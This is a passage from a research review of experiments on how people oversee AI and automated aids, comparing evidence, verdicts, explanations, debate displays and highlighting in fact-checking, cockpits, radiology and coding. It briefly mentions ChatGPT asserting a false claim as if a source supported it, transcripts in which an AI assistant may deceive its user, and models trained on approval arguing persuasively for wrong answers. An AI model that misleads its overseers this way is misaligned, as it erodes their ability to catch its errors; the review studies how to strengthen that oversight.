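People who read the paragraphs and people who read the explanation had almost the same overall accuracy, 73% and 74%. The paragraphs took two and a half minutes per claim to read, and the explanation took one. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read the explanation were less accurate than chance.

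Adding the paragraphs to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People who saw both took slightly longer than people who saw only the paragraphs, so they apparently read the paragraphs. But they were right on only 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw the paragraphs and no verdict. The groups were small, and each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, so the exact gap is uncertain.

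Quotes alone led to higher overall accuracy in the DeepMind study, while paragraphs and explanations tied in the ChatGPT study. The results differ mostly because of how often the AI was right. In the DeepMind study, replacing quotes alone with quotes, reasoning and labels raised accuracy by about 7 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. In the ChatGPT study, replacing paragraphs with an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong.

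If those rates held for AIs of any accuracy, the verdict display would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time in the DeepMind study and about 70% in the ChatGPT study. The DeepMind assistant was right on 60.5% of the selected sentences, well below its threshold, while ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, not far above its threshold. People's ability to catch errors fell by a similar amount in both studies.

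Evidence also helped people more in the ChatGPT study than in the DeepMind study, raising overall accuracy by 14 points compared with 6. The unaided people in the ChatGPT study had only the claim and their own knowledge, while DeepMind's unaided raters could search the web and find much of the evidence themselves.

### When the evidence is good and when it isn't

The ChatGPT study also gives some idea of how often a wrong verdict comes with good evidence. Si and colleagues found that the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to settle the claim in 163 of 200 cases. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those and 67.6% of the rest, so it got about 44 claims wrong. For about 32 of those 44, the paragraphs contained everything a reader needed.

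When a study finds that showing evidence does no harm where the AI is wrong, the result may mostly reflect people's ability to use good evidence that the AI misread. Showing the evidence is still valuable in those cases, because someone else gets a chance to read it properly. But we can learn little from such a result about what happens when the evidence is bad.

People did much worse when the paragraphs left out something they needed, whether they saw only the paragraphs or also an explanation. Some of the claims with incomplete paragraphs may have been harder anyway, but the result fits the worry that readers judge a claim by what they are shown.

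For example, one false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. One person read the paragraphs, saw a couple of tours and a lot about songs, and judged the claim true. ChatGPT had listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence did not support eleven. Its verdict was more useful here than a pointer to the evidence, because no single passage could show that there had been no other tours. A reader had to count the known ones and notice what was missing.

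### Two opposing cases

In both studies, people who saw arguments for both sides were misled less often than people who saw a single argument, but they also lost most of the benefit of a correct argument. In the ChatGPT study, when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people were right on 35% of claims with one explanation and 56% with explanations for both sides. When ChatGPT's verdict was right, their accuracy fell from 87% with one explanation to 73% with both.

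People often decided based on which argument was more convincing, which is risky when a model can argue well for either side. One false claim stated that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager, when he actually ranks fifth. In arguing for the claim, ChatGPT just repeated that he was third, as though Wikipedia supported it, and some people believed it. This group saw only the arguments, not the relevant Wikipedia passage, which would have shown that the claim was false.

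In about a quarter of their written reasons, people noted that both explanations supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which revealed the answer it favored. A model that could argue better for a false claim would not give people this clue.

DeepMind's debate display included quotes, reasoning and labels for both sides. Raters who saw it were 64.9% accurate overall, the lowest of the ten groups but not clearly below unaided raters. They did about as well as unaided raters whether the assistant's main label was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suspected that many raters had ignored the display, since it had twice as much text as the next longest one. They also had not trained the assistant to argue for a side it would not have chosen. Neither study let the two sides answer each other, so these results provide little evidence about longer debates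 in which one side can expose the other's mistakes.

### When the verdict is always on screen

Many products show a verdict and its sources together, so the practical question is often whether to add an explanation. The DeepMind study did not test this, because none of its groups saw quotes and a label without the reasoning. *Show me the evidence*, from January 2026, includes a group that saw something close to that combination.

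The study's 208 participants each looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a verdict and a certainty figure from Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model, and could click on two boxes to read the documents the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty figure. The model was wrong on half the claims.

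One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. According to one document, the claim came from a distorted quotation. The original went on to say that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of the verdict picked out that passage, so a participant could learn the main point without opening the document.

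Many did exactly that. In the group with no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty and 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict. But the groups accepted the model's wrong verdicts at similar rates:

| Group | Accepted correct verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
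| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |

None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant. The explanations reduced how much people read without clearly changing how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. This may be because the explanations quoted the parts of the documents that mattered. Some participants said they caught the model's mistakes by noticing that its explanation did not match the evidence.

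This result is more encouraging about explanations than those of the DeepMind and ChatGPT studies. But all three groups saw the verdict and could read the evidence, so the study can't show whether the verdict itself made people worse at catching errors.

The answer options may also have made people more sceptical. Participants could either use the AI's prediction or "do more research". Declining a wrong verdict is easier than working out the right answer, and people may decline just because they are unsure. In the DeepMind and ChatGPT studies, people had to judge the claim itself.

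The experimenters originally asked participants to judge the claim too. In early trials, people tended to concentrate on the documents and pay little attention to the model's verdict and explanation, so the experimenters changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people engage with the AI. Only three people took part in those trials, but their behaviour suggests that a verdict may have less influence when the evidence is short and close at hand. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links to outside pages they were given.

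People with easy access to evidence may still weigh it badly. The experimenters hid where each document came from, so participants looked for other signs of reliability, and some trusted documents more if they contained statistics. Someone could have misled those participants by adding a few numbers to a document.

Participants were also more willing to use verdicts with high certainty (62.6%) than those with low certainty (46.5%). In this experiment the two kinds were wrong equally often, although favoring high-certainty verdicts would usually be sensible. A reader therefore needed the documents to tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

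### Tasks other than fact-checking

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI could do better together on a wider set of problems. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led this project. The 1,886 items included questions about long stories, graduate-level science questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, beat unaided people by about 19 points on average.

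Giving people the items the AI was least confident about helped much less than it had in the DeepMind study. The best method reached 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items those were.

Xu and colleagues then tried two forms of help on the items where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

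Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires people to do worse with help than without it, because they did no worse on the items the AI got wrong. Their accuracy also couldn't have fallen much, since they got only 19.3% of those items right unaided. Shi and colleagues did find a drop in accuracy when they showed candidate answers, but their unaided raters had a higher starting accuracy of 36.7%.

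In the second form of help, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and answered those it had high confidence in. It asked the person about the rest, then combined the answers into a final one. Compared with people working unaided, this raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required searching and by 25 points on questions about long stories. The gain on the stories is almost no evidence about human oversight, though, because the AI answered nearly all of the smaller questions itself.

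The second method got all 17 transcripts that might contain deception wrong. That is a small sample, but the reason for the failure is fairly clear. The AI broke the topic of the conversation into smaller questions, instead of breaking down the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the smaller questions were about gardening, so people never got to judge the assistant's behaviour.

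Neither form of help was evidence alone, so the study can't show whether the advantage of quotes carries over to these tasks. But when people answered questions about long stories, a candidate answer often helped by sending them back to read a passage they had missed, which hints that the advantage might carry over. Pointing them to the passage without suggesting an answer might have worked as well, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

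## Experiments in cockpits, clinics and other decisions: reporting a state or recommending an action

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, compared forms of computer help long before language models existed. They distinguished a *status display*, which reports a condition, from a *command display*, which recommends an action. In a cockpit, a status display might report ice on the tail, while a command display might recommend raising the flaps.

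A status display such as "Ice on the tail" states a conclusion, which may be wrong, so it is not quite evidence-pointing assistance. But it covers only part of the problem and leaves the pilot to work out the response. These experiments therefore mostly compare a verdict on part of the problem with a verdict on all of it.

### Ice on the wing, ice on the tail

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) reports an early comparison in which participants had to identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. The computer gave some participants the aircraft's identity, some a recommended action, and some both. All three kinds of help improved performance when the computer was right. When it was wrong, performance fell least among those given only the identity.

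The best-known experiment tested professional pilots in icy weather. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and the two recoveries are nearly opposite. Pilots lower the nose and add power to recover from a wing stall, but usually pull back and raise the flaps to recover from a tailplane stall. A pilot who misjudges where the ice is can therefore make the stall worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The displays were right 70% of the time.

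Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate but were worse than no display when they were inaccurate. The stall rate was 30% without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates held throughout, a display that was right 70% of the time would raise the overall stall rate to about 39%. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without a display.

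The stall figures don't distinguish between the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful both when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

Wrong status reports probably did so much damage because the pilots had little to check them against. In a survey for the same research project, 93% of 386 pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit. A reader can check a quote that an assistant points to, but a pilot who gets a report of ice on the tail has to decide whether to believe it without being able to look.

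The project's researchers thought a command might be better than a status display when a pilot had to respond at once, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. They preferred a status display when there was more time, or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One automated aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended choices in different ways. The aids were set to be right either 60% or 80% of the time.

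Correct advice made people faster. When the aid was 80% reliable, wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of their decisions more than wrong information did. When it was 60% reliable, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. The advantage of information over recommendations was therefore clearest with the more reliable aid. This matters for AI oversight because developers are most likely to hand over decisions to assistants that are usually right.

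Telling people when to doubt an aid can reduce the harm from its errors. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence in its current assessment. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

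In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, showing a confidence figure did not keep raters from accepting wrong labels. One likely reason is that the figure barely varied across the sentences in the main comparison, so it gave raters little help in spotting the assistant's mistakes. The pilots could also see how the aircraft responded to their actions, while a rater who accepts a wrong label usually gets no such feedback. Pilots with updated confidence figures were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

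### More automation, harder failures

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether failures have worse consequences as machines take over more of the work. It divided automation into four stages. In a hospital, for instance, software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The *degree of automation* is higher when the software reaches a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

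The table gives the average correlation between the degree of automation and each measure. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 that it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
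| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

This pattern is usually called the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It seemed strongest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this move, the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down.

The second figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, since few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The correlation of −0.90 therefore means that more automation was consistently associated with worse performance in those two experiments, but it does not measure how much worse.

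In the breakdown tests, the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand, so the results show how well an overseer can take over, not how well they handle bad advice. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice, and missing problems the machine had not flagged, as signs of poor situation awareness. The evidence on awareness was mixed. It got worse with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and got better in two.

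It is also unclear how well the pattern holds for experienced people doing realistic work. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and disputed the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation had shown no effect but denied that the experiment was a proper test.

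### Where a cockpit resembles AI oversight

A pilot with an icing aid and a rater with a fact-checking assistant are both responsible for the outcome, and both must decide case by case whether to follow help that is usually right.

But the line between analysing information and choosing an action falls in a different place for the rater. A pilot who learns that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response. The rater's only action is to enter a label, so seeing the label "Inaccurate" leaves nothing to choose, and the label works like a command even though it nominally reports a state. The rater's equivalent of a status display is a report on part of the question, such as a note that two sources give different dates.

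In the cockpit experiments, the experimenters decided when the icing aid would be wrong, and a wrong display looked the same as a right one. A language model, by contrast, can argue for its wrong answer, and training on human approval may have made its arguments more persuasive. The experiments may therefore understate the harm from a wrong verdict that comes with reasons. But pilots had seconds to react, while many overseers can take a few minutes to look something up.

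### Recommendations with and without reasons

In medicine, one number can be both a report and a recommendation. Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and the grade largely determines the next step, such as routine screening, an early repeat scan or a biopsy.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a grade that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI system. The first ten grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

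| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested grade was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. There were only five of them, so their exact error rate is uncertain. None of the radiologists graded the scans without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have made anyway. It would be surprising, though, if inexperienced radiologists normally got four scans in five wrong.

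Adding reasons to a recommendation can make people follow it more often without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some screeners worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation with no reasons, and some saw one with a written rationale.

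Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than screeners who had not seen it. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the screeners working alone, as judged against detailed expert evaluations. The group given written rationales followed the AI more often than the group given only recommendations, but its decisions were no better.

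The recommendations were useful, and the rationales seem mainly to have made them more persuasive. Lane and colleagues thought the rationales might even have led screeners to reject some very promising proposals. An organisation would have trouble noticing such errors because it seldom learns what a rejected proposal would have achieved. There are also no known correct answers to check the screeners' decisions against. Expert evaluations are the best standard available, but experts may share the AI's tendency to favour conventional proposals.

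### Explanations without a recommendation

If reasons mainly persuade people to accept the recommendation, one remedy is to give the reasons without the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tried this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, which reports three experiments on nutrition choices. They measured both what people learned and how well they chose.

In the first experiment, people saw a simulated AI's recommendation and explanation before choosing. In the second, they chose first and then saw both. Their decisions improved in both experiments, but they showed no sign of learning. In the third experiment, people saw only the explanation and had to work out the choice themselves. They made better decisions and also learned.

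Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation because they couldn't get an answer any other way. For example, someone who reads that only one of two meals contains beans has to connect beans with protein to decide which meal has more protein. They can then make that connection again without the AI. An overseer who might have to work without the assistant needs to learn this way.

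Like selected quotes, an explanation can still hint at the answer, for instance by mentioning only the protein in one of two meals. The method also relies on sound explanations. The nutrition experiments show that people can learn from good explanations, but they could presumably learn something false from bad ones.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) criticized most explanation tools for giving a recommendation and then defending it, which draws attention to one option and leaves people to accept or reject it. Experts working on a hard case usually consider several possibilities and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the person picks a hypothesis and the machine supplies the evidence for and against it, without having to indicate which hypothesis is right.

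A doctor might ask what evidence supports a diagnosis of pneumonia and what counts against it, then ask the same about heart failure. The tool shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis side by side, which many pointing tools don't do. But the doctor has to think of the right hypothesis, or the tool has to list it. Otherwise, the doctor may never see the evidence for, say, a blood clot in the lung.

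Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built and tested a version in *Towards the New XAI*. They measured each piece of evidence by its *weight of evidence*:

weight = log [ probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false ].

In a made-up example, 60% of expensive houses have a large garage, compared with 20% of other houses. The ratio is 3, so a large garage has a positive weight for the hypothesis that a house is expensive. If the percentages were the other way round, the ratio would be a third and the weight would be negative. A weight of zero means the evidence doesn't change how likely the hypothesis is.

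People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation or people who got only an explanation of the AI's choice. They also relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject its view when it was right. The same tradeoff appeared in the fact-checking studies, but here overall accuracy went up.

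The approach doesn't completely hide the AI's conclusion. When pieces of evidence are independent, their weights can be added, so a reader who sees all the weights for every hypothesis could work out which one the AI favours. But the reader has to do some reasoning to get there, and can notice along the way that one of the weights looks wrong. Such weights are also much easier to calculate for a statistical model with a fixed list of features than for a language model's opinion of a legal brief.

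### A computer that checks the person's work

Another way to avoid recommending an answer is to let the person solve the case and have the computer criticise the solution. Such a *critiquing system* takes the problem and the user's full or partial solution as input. It doesn't need to be able to solve every case, because it can catch a known type of mistake with quite limited knowledge.

The best evidence comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, technologists may need to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. They mix the patient's serum with a panel of red cells whose markers are known and look for reactions. If the serum doesn't react with a cell carrying a certain marker, the technologist can often rule out the matching antibody. A technologist who applies this rule in the wrong circumstances can rule out an antibody that is present, and the patient may then receive blood that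 their immune system attacks.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues described a program that let technologists mark up test results on screen as they would on paper. The program intervened when a technologist made a faulty inference. Guerlain and colleagues tested it on four cases, and technologists who used it misdiagnosed significantly fewer of them than technologists who had no decision support.

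*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, the fuller account from 1999, reports that technologists with the critic made no misdiagnoses on cases within the program's competence. The most useful result is that they also did better than those without it on a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. A program that solves cases outright may do badly just outside the range its designers planned for, a weakness known as *brittleness*. An earlier paper on antibody identification, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (1996), compares designs with this problem in mind. A technologist who is already working through the evidence may notice that something doesn't fit, even if the program misses it.

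This setting was favourable for a critic because antibody identification has explicit rules and the program had access to each step the technologist took. An overseer who reads a report and marks it "accurate" leaves no record of their steps. To get the same kind of help, they would have to record which claims they had checked and against what. The critic also gave verdicts, since it marked particular steps as wrong, but these were on the person's own reasoning, which the person knew well enough to defend or correct.

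### Deciding before seeing the verdict

The blood-bank program responded only after the technologist had acted. In a simpler arrangement, the person gives a complete answer before seeing the AI's verdict. The person still gets a second opinion but has a reason to examine the evidence first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of slowing people down: making them wait for the AI's recommendation and showing it only when they asked. Compared with showing a recommendation and explanation from the start, these measures together reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

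The reduction may come partly from people sticking to their own answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also considered the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

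Deciding before seeing the AI's advice protects people's judgement from the AI's errors, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at telling good advice from bad. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against correct advice too. In Gajos and Mamykina's second nutrition experiment, people who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation still didn't learn from them.

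The procedure does give an organisation a record of what people think without the AI's verdict, which it can't get when the verdict is on screen from the start. If first answers became less accurate over several months, that would suggest people were losing the skill, or had stopped trying because they knew the AI would answer next.

With this arrangement, an assistant saves no time, because the person still has to judge every case alone, and reconsidering takes extra time. The made-up reviewer from earlier, who disagreed with the AI on 34 of 100 items, would judge all 100 alone and then take a second look at those 34. A hospital may accept the extra work for scans that could show cancer. A company with a million chatbot answers to check would have to limit the arrangement to a sample, or to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

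## Studies of highlighting, including what people miss outside the marks

Making people answer before they see an AI's verdict costs time, while highlighting is supposed to save it. A highlight is the barest form of pointing, and it is ambiguous. If an assistant marks the renewal clause of a contract, the mark could mean any of these:

- Relevance: the clause bears on the question the overseer has to answer.
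- Influence: the clause drove the model's prediction that the contract is risky.
- Uncertainty: the model is unsure whether it has read the clause correctly.

An overseer should closely read a clause marked as relevant, ask whether one marked as influential deserved its influence, and check one marked as uncertain against something else. Depending on the kind of mark, an unmarked clause is irrelevant, uninfluential or read with confidence, but the missing mark doesn't mean that the clause is harmless.

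### Marks for relevance

Good highlighting of relevant text makes people faster, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate. For *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), Ramírez, Baez and colleagues collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 online workers on three sorting tasks. Workers decided whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether an abstract described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book.

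The highlights came mostly from earlier workers, who had marked the text that supported their own answers. Two researchers then graded each highlight as useful or not. Four groups saw useful highlights on different shares of their documents: none, a third, two thirds or all. A fifth group saw everyone's highlights combined, with the most often highlighted words shaded darkest, and a sixth group saw plain text.

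With useful highlights throughout, the median time to judge a book review fell from 15.6 seconds to 9.5. People also finished the social technology task faster, but not the older adults task. Accuracy did not clearly improve on any of the three tasks.

Bad highlights could reduce accuracy. On the book reviews, the group with useful highlights on a third of documents was less accurate than every other group, including the one whose highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the time people took, and suggested that workers who never got a useful highlight had learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere. Workers who sometimes got useful ones had a reason to keep following them.

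In a second experiment, Ramírez and colleagues gave 255 workers more and longer abstracts, with useful highlights on 83% of documents. Decisions took 34% to 44% less time with highlights, and median accuracy was 67% either way. The comparison is flawed, though, because the plain-text group may have been more committed. When the pages were longer, 23% of the workers offered plain text went through with the task, against 41% of those offered highlighted text.

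The third experiment used highlights generated by software. Depending on the program and the task, between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, and none of the programs improved accuracy. Today's language models would probably choose better passages than these 2019 programs, but they could repeat one of the failures. When asked to find the text about social technology, a question-answering program would mark something even in papers on other subjects. It should have marked nothing, or marked the sentence showing that the paper was about something else.

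### Marked facts and wrong answers

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested relevance marks on language models' answers. In its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, a model repeats the question with the key facts tagged, then tags the places in its answer where it uses them. Each fact has the same colour in the question and the answer, so the reader can trace each number back to the question.

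Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Judged correctly when the answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
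| Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights worked about a quarter faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for the other group. Individual scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that the 17-point drop in accuracy on wrong answers is unlikely to be chance, while the 6-point gain on right answers could easily be.

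The scoring probably exaggerates both differences. When students ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded them as having judged the answer to be wrong. The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out would have raised that group's score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy by about 3 points on typical test sets, because models answer most of those questions correctly. By their figures, highlights improve accuracy once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. In the two fact-checking studies, the thresholds for replacing evidence with a verdict were similar, at 74% and 70%. In this experiment, then, highlights had much the same effect as a verdict, making people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right.

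Selected quotes did no detectable harm in the DeepMind study, but its raters saw them without the assistant's label or reasoning. The students saw a finished answer with its reasoning, and the colours made that reasoning look well founded.

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted show how this happens. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned kicks of 46 and 19 yards, then a game-ending kick of 37 yards. The model didn't highlight the last one and answered two instead of three. Another question asked how many minutes fog would take to cover a city 85 miles wide if it covered 5 miles every 241 minutes. The model correctly divided 85 by 5 to get 17, but gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In such a case, the highlights can accurately mark where the numbers came from, but they don't show whether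 the multiplication is right.

### Marks for what drove a prediction

Highlighting what influenced a model is useful only if people can tell why it had that influence. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers made up the fake ones. A simple classifier that gives each word a weight was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews.

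Eighty people saw each display, and each person judged 20 reviews. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in each review but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

| What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Highlighted words, no label | Slightly higher |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
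| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and the statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Labels produced much larger gains than highlights alone. People had trouble seeing what the highlighted words meant. One participant had noticed in the training examples that a fake review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern in the test. A reader can't check the word "my" the way they can check a quote about vitamin C. Lai and Tan suspected that highlights might not have helped at all without the training examples.

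The gains from labels are poor evidence about independent judgement. People working alone did barely better than chance, so they had little judgement to lose, and anyone who followed every label would have scored 87%. People who saw labels and highlighted words followed 78.7% of the labels and scored 72.5%. They would have scored 71.2% if they had followed the same share of labels at random. Nearly all of their accuracy therefore came from how often they followed the classifier, and very little came from choosing which labels to follow.

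Those two figures also imply that participants followed about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones, so they caught only about a quarter of the classifier's mistakes. Random guessing would have caught half. Labels clearly helped more for sorting a large batch of reviews. The study can't show which form of help is better for catching a classifier's errors, because testing that requires participants who can do the task to some extent on their own.

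Lai and Tan also tried highlighting words at random. People followed the label 73.4% of the time with random highlights, significantly more often than with the label alone. Real highlights raised the figure further, so the choice of words mattered, but part of the effect came from the mere presence of highlights. Stating the classifier's accuracy had a similar effect, and even people told that it was only 50% accurate followed it more than people told nothing about its accuracy. When the statement added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the classifier about as often as those told nothing.

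### Marks for uncertainty

Marks that show where a model is unsure have the best record for helping people catch errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people choose one car from each of several pairs by comparing cargo space with length. In the first experiment, with 90 people, the last pair included a car whose cargo space the language model tended to get wrong. On that pair, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of people using the model. Nobody who got a wrong figure from the model queried it again.

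The second experiment tested a remedy on 120 people, who all used a language model. A model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates. For one group, the software coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less. For a second group, it also coloured the more probable measurements green. A third group saw plain text.

When the model's first reply was likely to contain an error, 26% of the people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red marks and 58% of those with red and green marks. The marks helped by making people ask again. Among people who put the whole comparison into one query, 2 of 19 with plain text followed it up in a meaningful way, as did 15 of 31 in the two groups with colours. On the easier pairs, accuracy was high in all three groups.

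Spatharioti and colleagues set up the experiment so that asking again would help, by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. A real model may repeat its mistake when asked again. They also arranged for the errors to appear in red, so the experiment can't show what happens when a wrong number appears in green or without colour. Even with a warning on the screen, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car.

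Marks based on the same kind of probability did not help programmers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a faulty solution written by OpenAI's Codex model, and ten minutes per task. Each programmer did one task with no marks, one with marks on the tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and one with marks on the tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when fixing the same code. The two kinds of marks covered almost the same amount of text.

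| | No marks | Improbable tokens marked | Tokens others had changed marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed by the finished code | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens left as they were | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Unmarked tokens left as they were | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Programmers finished significantly faster with marks based on earlier edits than with marks based on probability. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The probability marks often fell on correct code, such as the names of new variables and the words that open a function. In one task they did not cover the keyword "end", even though Python has no such keyword.

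Low probability can mean that the model lacks the information to answer correctly, or that there are many good ways to continue. An improbable figure for a car's length is suspicious because a car has only one length, but an improbable variable name may be one of dozens that are suitable. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, though the arranged errors in the car experiment also contributed.

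The better marks came from people who had already fixed the same code, an advantage that a real tool would lack. Even so, they didn't cover every bug. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, the only mark was on a stray "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test the programmers could run, but the program still failed on one unusual input that the tests didn't include. Marks learned from other people's corrections will tend to leave out the errors those people missed.

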